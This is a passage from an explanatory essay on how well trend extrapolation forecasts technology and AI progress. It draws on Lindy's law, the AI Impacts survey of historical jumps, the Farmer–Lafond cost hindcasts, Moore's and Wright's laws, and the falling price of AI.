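A small test came that November, when a program called EfficientZero learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky at first thought that this falsified Christiano's view. An outside estimate then suggested that the program needed about a quarter as much practice as an earlier system, and Christiano guessed that the previous two years had brought improvements of about fourfold and then twofold. Yudkowsky conceded the point. This progress was gradual by both men's standards, but a forecaster who extrapolated from the twofold year would have been wrong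 by a factor of two the next year.

In the comments under their exchange, Yudkowsky observed that he and Christiano both tend to forecast the near future by extending straight-line trends for as long as they hold. If so, years of accurate short-term forecasts would do little to show which of them is right about the long term. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff but still gave a fast one a probability of about one in three.

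### How long an unexplained trend lasts

People who doubt AI forecasts often point out that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander agrees but replies that this doesn't show when the flattening will happen. Official forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, and United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to steady, but both trends continued. Early in 2026, one team fitted a flattening curve to AI data, and the next model exceeded the curve's prediction.

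Alexander thinks the best way to forecast the end of a trend is to understand its causes. If nobody does, he suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it has lasted already, a rule known as Lindy's law. The rule follows from treating the present as a random moment in the trend's life. Let T be the trend's age and u the fraction of its life that has passed, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The whole life is T/u, so the trend will last at least another t years if u is no greater than T/(T + t). Therefore

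chance of lasting at least t more years = T/(T + t).

Under this formula, a trend has a 50% chance of ending within a further period equal to its current age. Alexander gives the example of a geyser. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, it has an 86% chance of erupting in the next hour. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years.

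The rule is very imprecise. For a seven-year-old trend, the central 95% range for the remaining life runs from about two months to 273 years. The mean remaining life is infinite, because the formula assigns so much probability to very long lifetimes. Alexander's "on average, another seven years" is therefore true only if "average" refers to the median.

The result also depends heavily on when the trend started. Alexander says to count from the last time it changed shape, but that depends on which trend is meant. General improvement through deep learning, the method behind today's AI, goes back to about 2012, while the ECI's present speed of 14 points a year dates only from September 2024. The formula gives these chances of a change:

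| Start of the trend | Age in years | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 7% | 18% | 26% |
| 2019 | 7 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| September 2024 | 2.25 | 31% | 57% | 69% |

It is reasonable to use one of the upper rows to judge whether AI will keep improving. A forecast of the ECI score in three years, however, depends on the rate of improvement holding, and the rule gives a more than 50% chance that it won't.

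The rule that a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has assumes that we are observing it at a random moment. But people start to study a trend once it has become impressive or when they suspect that it is about to break, and they rarely study trends that ended early. The rule also assumes complete ignorance of how long such trends last. Before taking a trend's age into account, it treats lifespans of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years as equally likely. Applied to an 80-year-old person, it would give an even chance of living another 80 years. Similarly, an older trend may be nearer its end if it uses up a limited resource, such as investors' money. If changes of speed happen at random every four years on average, a trend's age is irrelevant, and the chance of a change within two years is always 39%.

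Alexander uses the rule against people who expect AI progress to level off soon, and it does require them to explain why. But an acceleration would also end the trend, and the formula doesn't predict the direction or size of the change.

The Phillips curve shows that knowing a trend's causes can be a better guide to whether it will last than knowing its age. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that between 1861 and 1957 British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Judged by its age alone, the relationship had only about a one-in-seven chance of failing within 15 years. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued from theory that such a relationship would not last, and in the 1970s high inflation and high unemployment occurred together. AI forecasters know some of the causes of their trend, such as how quickly companies can build data centres, but they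 have no comparable theory of why more computing power makes models more capable.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Even if a trend holds, it may be of little help in predicting abilities that AI does not yet have. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation is often the best way to forecast progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor guide to the rest. When Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 which jobs computers could take over, they assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write down rules for it. A few years later, when the leading systems mainly classified and predicted things, some economists described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation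 or answering questions, all of them prominent by 2025.

Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that 23% of those would be profitable to automate. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks, and multiplying this by a cost saving of about 15% gives roughly 0.7%. The calculation is reasonable for cheaper and better versions of existing models, but the answer would triple if AI came to affect 60% of tasks instead of 20%.

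The logistic formula behind the ECI shows why scores near zero mislead. If a benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty 30 ECI points above the capability of today's best model, and capability rises by 14 points a year, the expected score goes from 0.2% to 3.4% in the first year. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% after about 30 more years, but the formula gives 93% after two more years.

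Defenders of trend-following can answer that forecasters should extrapolate the capability index and then convert it into scores. This works once some models score above zero, because their results show how hard the benchmark is. If every model scores zero, forecasters cannot tell whether the benchmark is 40 points too hard or 400. Erdil also gives only examples of people who expected too little progress, although others expected too much. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

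For tasks that AI cannot do at all, Erdil would start from the human brain. He estimates that it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and therefore about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. AI developers already have that much computing power, and on most tasks as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, so they are missing a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and Erdil calculates that this took far less than the equivalent of 10⁴⁵ operations. He estimates that AI developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far, and assumes that the total they will need is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between that amount and 10⁴⁵.

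If developers' total use of computing power grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the fifteen factors of ten above 10³⁰, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The result depends on the range he chose, and an upper limit of 10³⁶ would raise the 20% to 50%. The duration rule also assumes that probability is spread evenly over factors of ten, but of time rather than computing power. The method still relies on a trend, since it assumes that computing power use will grow a thousandfold.

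In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. He extrapolated that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Discussing the forecast with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky said that Moravec had been right about the hardware but that human-level AI had not followed in 2010. Christiano thought Moravec had meant the later date, which still looked reasonable. Moravec's trend in computing power held up well, but the two interpretations of his forecast put human-level AI twenty years apart.

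## How often past technologies made sudden jumps

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether new technologies usually arrive gradually, a question that history partly answers. Researchers at AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. They found ten events that clearly broke with the earlier trend, each bringing more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Jumps this large were uncommon even among technologies that people had suggested because they seemed to have advanced suddenly.

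### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made sudden jumps. Some came from the public, who could earn a bounty for good ones, and others from searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for data on something each technology should have affected, such as the weight of cotton that one worker could clean in a day. They have not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions.

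For each new record, AI Impacts calculated how many years it was ahead of the earlier trend, which they usually took to be a straight line or exponential growth. They counted a jump of at least a hundred years as large, and called a jump "robust" if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The robustness test excludes many huge figures that come from thin data. For example, Columbus's second Atlantic crossing was so much faster than his first that the difference equals 1,465 years of progress. *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* attributes this to chance, the crew's experience and Columbus knowing where he was going.

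The survey found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends, caused by 63 events. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, ten of these events produced large, robust jumps. The other 53 were smaller or less robust: five produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years, and 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to mean much. These are the ten:

| Year | Event | Measure | Jump in years |
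|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Same | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
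| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Power of explosives by weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Grace expects errors in the details but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

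Large, robust jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities* points out that this is the share of already promising candidates that passed the final checks, not the share of all technologies that jump. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound, although it studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

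The estimated chance of a jump also depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. The average trend had a large, robust jump in 0.1% of years, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. For a measure with one new record a year, the chance of a jump in a decade would be 1% at the yearly rate and 13% at the rate per data point.

Measuring jumps in years makes them almost impossible in a fast-moving field. At the ECI's older speed of 6 points a year, a ten-year jump would require one model to gain 60 points, three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. By this standard, the speed of AI progress could double without producing a jump. The survey found no jump in either of its AI measures. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly that Grace calls a point four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching". AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, was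 only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

Jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of ships. Trends in these features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. When shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, a title for the fastest liner across the Atlantic, the speed record rose in small steps. Later, in the era of flight, fewer people seem to have pursued the record, and it rose less steadily. This weakly supports Christiano's argument that competition makes progress smoother.

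### The transatlantic telegraph

Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by steamship, which took about nine days at the record speed of 14 knots. That August, a telegraph cable began carrying messages. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours.

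AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures progress by the time needed to send 140 characters, or about 25 words. At the pace of the Queen's message this would take about four hours, which is 53 times as fast as a ship. Columbus's second voyage averaged 5.8 knots in 1493, so the record had grown by about 0.24% a year since then. A rough version of the calculation is therefore

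years of progress = ln(53) / ln(1.0024) ≈ 1,650.

Based on the pace of the president's reply, the jump equals about 2,000 years of earlier progress, close to AI Impacts' figure of 2,085. If ships had gained a fixed fraction of a knot each year, the same calculation would give about 32,000 years. The exact size of the jump means little, but it is far larger than a century in every version of the calculation.

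The result also depends on the length of the message. A ship could carry any number of pages, so the cable was no faster than a ship for a text of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts says it chose a message length of 140 characters "somewhat arbitrarily". It did not look for jumps between 1493 and 1841 because the data were too incomplete.

The jump disappears on a broader measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies how much information a system can carry by how far it can carry it, and finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. (AI Impacts has since found errors on that page but thinks they probably don't affect the conclusion.) Similarly, nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive power by weight, but not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. AI Impacts chose measures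 that a suspected breakthrough should have affected, so it was more likely to find jumps than if it had chosen the measures beforehand.

The 1858 cable failed after about 400 messages, when an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signal and destroyed the insulation. Messages went by ship again for the next eight years. A chart of records still shows the 1858 speed throughout those years, even though nobody could send messages that fast.

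### What happened to the speed of progress

After a jump, progress usually did not return to its old rate, so adding the jump to the old trend line would not usually have been enough to correct a forecast. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of speed, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with jumps also had a sharp change of speed, compared with at most one of the 18 without jumps. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and the same few data points often determine both the size of the jump and the new rate.

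The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Someone who expected the old rate to continue from the new record of just over 90 kelvin would have predicted a rise of less than half a degree by 1988, but the record reached about 125 kelvin that year. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic also began to rise faster. Liners raised it by about 0.3 knots a year between 1884 and 1909, and aircraft raised it by 3.6 knots a year between 1919 and 1938.

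Other jumps led to a standstill. About a century after building the 62-metre Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians built a pyramid of 146 metres, and nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years. A jump therefore gives forecasters a reason to doubt that the old rate of progress will continue, but they can't infer the new rate from the jump alone.

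The rate of progress can also change without a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. The new records came so close together that none was more than ten years ahead of the straight line through all earlier records, so the trend has no jumps on AI Impacts' main measure. Forecasters who relied on the previous rate would still have been wrong by about 160 miles per hour after one year.

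### Whether people could see the jumps coming

Grace argues that an observer following the progress of rockets could plausibly have predicted the 1957 jump in transatlantic speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 averaged 288 knots, so once missiles had the range, they were certain to break the speed record by a huge margin.

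The transatlantic flight of 1919 was similar. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, was already about as fast as the record liner of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft improved for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic speed record because they could not yet cross the ocean. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record jumped to reflect all those years of improvement at once. The attempt was also public, since the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first crossing. The jump could not be predicted from ship speeds alone, but people who followed aircraft could estimate its size and approximate date.

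The telegraph cables, the *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge were also public projects that took years, but public projects can fail. Ships made five attempts to lay a transatlantic cable between 1857 and 1866. Three failed, one produced a cable that soon broke, and the last gave a lasting connection. In 1865 the cable snapped after more than a thousand miles, which delayed success by a year. Informed people knew messages might soon cross the ocean in hours, but could not have known whether this would happen in 1857 or 1866.

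Secrecy hid two of the other jumps from most people. The German army did not announce the Paris Gun before shelling Paris with it, and the United States developed nuclear weapons in secret. Some physicists foresaw the bomb, and in 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about it. But people could not have predicted the bomb from the trend in chemical explosives, because it depended on nuclear fission, which scientists had discovered only in 1938.

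The superconductor was the clearest scientific surprise, though most of that surprise came a year before the jump. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that reached roughly that temperature. This was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, but it showed that an unexpected class of materials could work. Another ceramic in that class produced the big jump in 1987. Specialists therefore had about a year's warning, which they could hardly have got from the temperature record alone.

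Of the ten jumps, six had causes that an outsider could have followed, two came from secret weapons programmes, and one came from a scientific surprise. For the pyramid, there is no evidence either way. This count relies on hindsight because AI Impacts did not collect forecasts from the time. It also leaves out publicly announced projects that never produced a jump, so it cannot show how often a forecaster who believed such announcements would have been right.

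### Algorithms and commercial products

Two studies avoid the bias of selecting technologies for their apparent jumps. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) examined 113 families of algorithms, each a group of step-by-step computer procedures for solving the same problem, such as sorting a list. It took the families from 57 textbooks and traced improvements through more than 1,137 research papers. An algorithm counted as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly as the problem got larger.

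Sherry and Thompson contrast the smooth improvement of computer hardware with the "large, but infrequent" improvements in algorithms. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. About half the families hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The typical family improved by 15% a year for problems with a million inputs, and 30% of families improved faster than hardware.

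One example is finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 they reached n. For a list of a million numbers, the total gain was a factor of a trillion. No further improvement of this kind was possible, because any method has to read each number at least once. Averaged from 1977 to 2019, the gain is 93% a year, although all of it came in the first five years. Someone who applied that average in 1990 would have wrongly expected further improvement.

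However, the definition of improvement exaggerates the jumpiness, because it ignores any change that makes an algorithm, say, 20% faster at every input size and counts only large steps. Sherry and Thompson found that ignoring such constant factors usually doesn't distort the total gain, but this doesn't show whether small gains filled the gaps between the large ones. They also excluded algorithms that give approximate answers, and therefore most of what machine-learning systems do.

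Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, gathered 804 yearly records of 25 technologies in six commercial product markets, including those for lamps, computer screens and car batteries. Some earlier researchers held that a technology follows an S-curve, while others held that long stable periods alternate with sudden large improvements.

To represent irregular progress, Sood and colleagues modelled each technology as a series of waits, each followed by a step up in performance. The model estimates the next wait and step from the technology's own past and from the other technologies. Estimated waits range from about 20 years for incandescent bulbs, with steps of 12%, to 15 months for magnetic storage, with steps of about 40%. When steps come as often as they do in magnetic storage, progress looks much like a smooth curve.

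Sood and colleagues tested the step model by hiding the last five years of data for each technology. Its median error was about 22%, compared with 31% for the best of the S-curves and 57% for exponential growth. But assuming no change also beat all the smooth curves, with an error of 27%. Adding information such as the number of competing technologies reduced the step model's error to 14%.

The data favour a step pattern to some extent, because performance can change only when a company releases a better product. The step model had the lowest error, or tied for it, on ten technologies, but on five of those its error was zero to two decimal places, probably because it correctly predicted no change. It did far worse on light-emitting diodes (LEDs), for which it predicted an improvement of about 40% every three or four years. Between 2005 and 2009, its forecasts of LED efficiency were typically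 off by a factor of four, and even the best of the eight methods in the comparison was off by a factor of three.

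## How well past technology trends could be forecast

Sood and colleagues' forecasts for LEDs missed by a factor of three or more within five years. To find out how large such errors usually are, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of the costs of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with lead time roughly as they would in a random walk with drift. They could be very large, but a forecaster could have known their likely size in advance.

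### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Each data series tracks the yearly cost of one unit of a technology, such as a transistor, a watt of solar capacity or a sequenced human genome. Most come from a Santa Fe Institute database, whose compilers took whatever data they could find. A typical series covers only 15 or 20 years. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear power. Dropping them makes the test somewhat too easy, because a forecaster at the time would not have known which costs would keep falling.

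The forecasting rule takes the average yearly percentage change in cost over the past five years and projects it forward from the latest figure. Farmer and Lafond treat this as a general form of Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, who observed in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals.

Before pooling the errors, Farmer and Lafond divided each one by the technology's own yearly noise, measured over the same five years as its trend. They did this because the technologies differ too much to compare directly. The cost of milk typically strayed from its trend by 2% a year, and the cost of computer memory by nearly 40%. If all the technologies follow a random walk with drift, the rescaled errors should have the same distribution for each of them.

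The forecast errors nearly matched the expected pattern, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a plain random walk implies. Assuming that 0.63 of each year's shock carries over to the next closed the gap at almost every lead time from one year to twenty. However, the researchers chose that value because it matched the errors. The individual series suggest an average of about 0.25, which the researchers' tests rejected as too low. The higher figure may be making up for other things missing from the model, such as trend breaks.

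The fitted model gives the following typical errors for forecasts based on five yearly changes. The last two columns show the factor by which the forecast cost would typically be too high or too low for PVC plastic (6% yearly noise) and solar panels (15%).

| Lead time | Error as a multiple of yearly noise | PVC | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.07 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
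| 10 years | 7.1 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 years | 13 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

At their average rates, PVC should become about four times cheaper in 20 years and solar panels about seven times cheaper. A 20-year solar forecast from five years of data has a typical error as large as the expected fall. Farmer and Lafond showed that the size of the errors is predictable, which is useful to a planner but does not make the errors small.

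Much of the error in long-range forecasts comes from estimating the rate of progress over only five years. In the model, using 16 years of data instead of four makes the typical error in a ten-year forecast about 30% smaller, and the real errors shrank by roughly that much. This is evidence against the rate of progress changing a lot over time, because older data would then have misled the forecaster. The evidence comes only from technologies with long enough records to make the comparison.

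Farmer and Lafond saw several clear trend breaks in their data but did not model them, so the forecast errors include any error the breaks caused. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. That is true of the collection as a whole, but someone forecasting a single technology may pick one whose trend is about to break. At long lead times, progress was slightly slower than forecast, which hints at bias, but up to 11 years ahead this could easily have been chance.

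### Faster technologies are noisier

Technologies that improved faster also strayed further from their trends. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the relation:

yearly noise = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement.

Both quantities are changes in the natural logarithm of cost, which are nearly the same as percentage changes when they are small. A technology that improves by 10% a year should have yearly noise of about 10%, and one that improves by 50% should have about 40%. The line accounts for 87% of the variation between technologies, but it depends heavily on transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. These five improved by more than 30% a year, and none of the other 48 improved by more than 12%.

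Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relation. They suggested that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

The price in a given year is harder to forecast for a fast-improving technology than for a slow-improving one, but the date when the price will reach a given level may be easier to forecast. Dividing an error in price by the rate of improvement converts it into an error in time. Transistors improved by 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale and had noise of 0.24, so a typical year's deviation equalled about six months of progress. Solar panels improved by 0.10 a year with noise of 0.15, so a typical deviation equalled eighteen months.

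### A forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar panel prices. Panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, about 2,330 times less than in 1956. From 33 years of yearly price changes, they estimated that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year. In 2013 dollars, their central forecast works out to 27 cents per watt for 2024 and 15 cents for 2030. They gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

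By late 2024, Chinese panels were selling on the world market for about 10 cents a watt, or roughly 8 cents in 2013 dollars, though buyers in countries with high tariffs, such as the United States, paid considerably more. The world price had fallen much faster than the central forecast but was still inside the 95% range, which for 2024 runs from about 6 cents to $1.24. The forecast correctly predicted that the price would keep falling, which many people doubted at the time. But the top of the range is about 20 times the bottom, so only an extraordinary price would have proved the forecast wrong.

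### Time or experience

In the general form of Moore's law, progress depends on time, while in an older rule it depends on how much manufacturers have produced. Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of building an aircraft fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. This pattern is now called Wright's law or the experience curve, and a common explanation is that people learn by doing.

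In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several variants on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. Their collection overlaps heavily with the one Farmer and Lafond used later. They fitted each rule to all the data before a given year and forecast the years after it. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind, and the two differed mainly at long lead times. A rule based on yearly production instead of total production did worse at short lead times. A formula that combined time and total production described the past well but made the worst forecasts, so Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

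Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. Choosing the best rule would have helped a forecaster much less than working on a technology whose costs were unusually easy to forecast, such as beer or aluminium. Nagy and colleagues used costs up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

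Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though its forecasts used the actual later production. This helped little because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The cost then falls by about 7% a year, a constant yearly rate, as Moore's law assumes. The two rules give different forecasts only if production's growth rate changes. If production began to double every eighteen months, Wright's law would predict a fall of 14% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7%.

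*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the comparison on 51 products, using five-year windows, and again found little difference. Its formula for the errors shows that Wright's law has a clear advantage only if growth in total production varies a lot from year to year, because otherwise the effect of production is hard to separate from the effect of time. It rarely does, since one unusual year hardly changes a total built up over decades.

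This leaves open which rule describes the cause of progress. Manufacturers may learn from producing more, but lower prices also lead people to buy more, and records in which everything grew smoothly cannot be used to separate the two effects. The cause matters to a government that wants to speed up a technology by subsidising it, because the subsidy will lower costs only if production drives progress. It also matters to anyone who expects production to speed up or slow down.

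### What experts missed

Researchers who model the world's energy system could have used a trend rule to forecast the cost of solar power, but most assumed a much slower fall. In 2022 Rupert Way, Matthew Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 of these modelers' projections for 2010 to 2020. On average, the projections had the cost falling by 2.6% a year, and none had it falling by more than 6%. It actually fell by about 15% a year. A solar system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 according to the average projection and $35 according to the trend rule, which extended the historical rate of about 10% a year. The actual cost was about $20, so the trend rule was too cautious, but far less so than the projections.

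*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, describes a similar test from 2021 on six energy technologies. The test compared forecasts based on expert interviews with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws, and all the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Trend-following, like expert judgment, can therefore miss an acceleration. Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

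Solar power also provides an example of a trend forecast that did badly. Farmer and Lafond mention that simply extrapolating the growth in solar energy use would bring it to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrast this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of its energy. The extrapolation was therefore much too high, while the agency's scenario looks too low. Farmer and Lafond warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth, and gave no error range for this forecast. Unlike the price of a panel, solar power's share of energy use also has an upper limit, so it cannot keep growing exponentially.

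### How Moore's law changed speed

Moore's law is the best-known example of a steady trend, but its pace has changed. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) studied the most advanced chips from Intel and its predecessor Fairchild between 1959 and 2013. The number of transistors per chip at first doubled every 14 months and later every 25. Part of the increase came from larger chips. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled every 17 months until about 1973 and every 33 months afterwards.

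A forecast that extended the earlier pace from 1973 would have overestimated density in 1983 by a factor of about 11. That error is large, but not unusual by the standards of Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. Given the yearly noise in transistor prices, the typical error in their model for a ten-year forecast from five years of data is a factor of 5.5. The error ranges are wide enough to contain many trend breaks, which helps explain how breaks can be common in their data without spoiling their results.

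The density record gave no sign that its pace was about to halve, but in 1975 Moore predicted a slowdown from doubling every year to doubling every two years. He had divided past progress into three sources, larger chips, smaller components and more efficient layouts, and he argued that engineers had little wasted space left to remove from the layouts. Burg and Ausubel date the slowdown in density to two years earlier, so his prediction was only partly a forecast. But he based it on the causes of progress, and two years of new data would hardly have been enough to establish the slowdown from the curve alone.

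Even the slower trend was less regular than it looks. Burg and Ausubel found six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Tenfold growth in nine years is a doubling every 32 or 33 months, so the waves are consistent with the long-run average. But a forecaster who applied that average at the start of a three-year standstill would have predicted twice the actual density at the end. The waves fit the data better than steady exponential growth does, even after a statistical penalty for their extra complexity. They may still look too regular, because Burg and Ausubel located them by searching for bursts of growth followed by flat stretches.

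*The real cost of sequencing* also describes Moore's law as a series of overlapping S-curves, one for each generation of technology. In this view, the trend continues only if a new generation is ready when the old one stops improving. Chipmakers worked to make sure one was, because they planned their research around Moore's law. A trend is probably easier to forecast when a whole industry adopts it as a schedule than when nobody is trying to maintain it.

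Extrapolating technology trends worked well over a suitable period. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the data for 2014 to 2018 fell within their prediction range. They had 44 years of data for a four-year forecast. AI forecasters have much less data relative to the period they are forecasting, because AI's current rate of progress dates only from 2024.

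### The pause in solar prices

Solar panel prices stopped falling for several years in the 2000s and even rose. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere had increased demand for purified silicon, the main raw material, faster than suppliers could expand production. The shortage ended around 2009, and by 2013 panels cost roughly three-quarters less than in 2008.

The best forecast in 2008 depended on whether the pause in falling prices was temporary. Extrapolating from the previous five years would have suggested that prices would stay roughly flat. Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of costs from 1977 to 2009. Costs at the end of that period were above the line, so their forecast began with a sharp drop. They noted that industry experts also expected the rise to be short-lived. Both forecasts were right, and the more recent data were a misleading guide to later prices.

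The price curve alone did not show this, because a rise caused by a shortage looks the same as the start of a lasting increase like the one in nuclear power costs. The price of silicon distinguished the two cases, because it was high enough to encourage suppliers to build new factories. Longer records can make forecasters less likely to extrapolate a pause, but they also make them slower to accept a real break in the trend.

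The pause has also made later forecasts less certain. Farmer and Lafond say it is why they estimated so much noise in solar prices, and therefore why their forecast range for 2024 was so wide.

### The price of AI

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) provides a price series for AI. It uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill to estimate how quickly the cost of a given level of performance has fallen. For each benchmark, Roodman finds the lowest cost of reaching a certain score at different dates. Since 2023, this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 30 cents a question. Within eighteen months, another OpenAI model reached the same score at 0.04 cents a question.

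*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye's (2026) summary of the study, compares AI's falling price with those of four other technologies. It estimates that AI's price fell 4 times as fast as DNA sequencing's, 6 times as fast as computing's, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries' and 54 times as fast as electricity's. The table converts these ratios into yearly rates. Its last column applies Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and noise, using both their straight line and a curve they fitted to the same data.

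| Technology | Cost divided each year by | Implied typical yearly deviation, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Lithium batteries | 1.15 | 1.13–1.14 |
| Computing | 1.5 | 1.3–1.4 |
| DNA sequencing | 1.9 | 1.4–1.7 |
| AI at a fixed score | 13 | 2.7–7 |

The line and the curve agree closely for slow technologies, but AI has improved about three times as fast as anything in the data behind them. Taken at face value, they imply that even a forecaster who knew the average rate exactly would typically misjudge AI prices three years ahead by a factor of 6 to 30. At 13-fold a year, that error equals only eight to sixteen months of progress.

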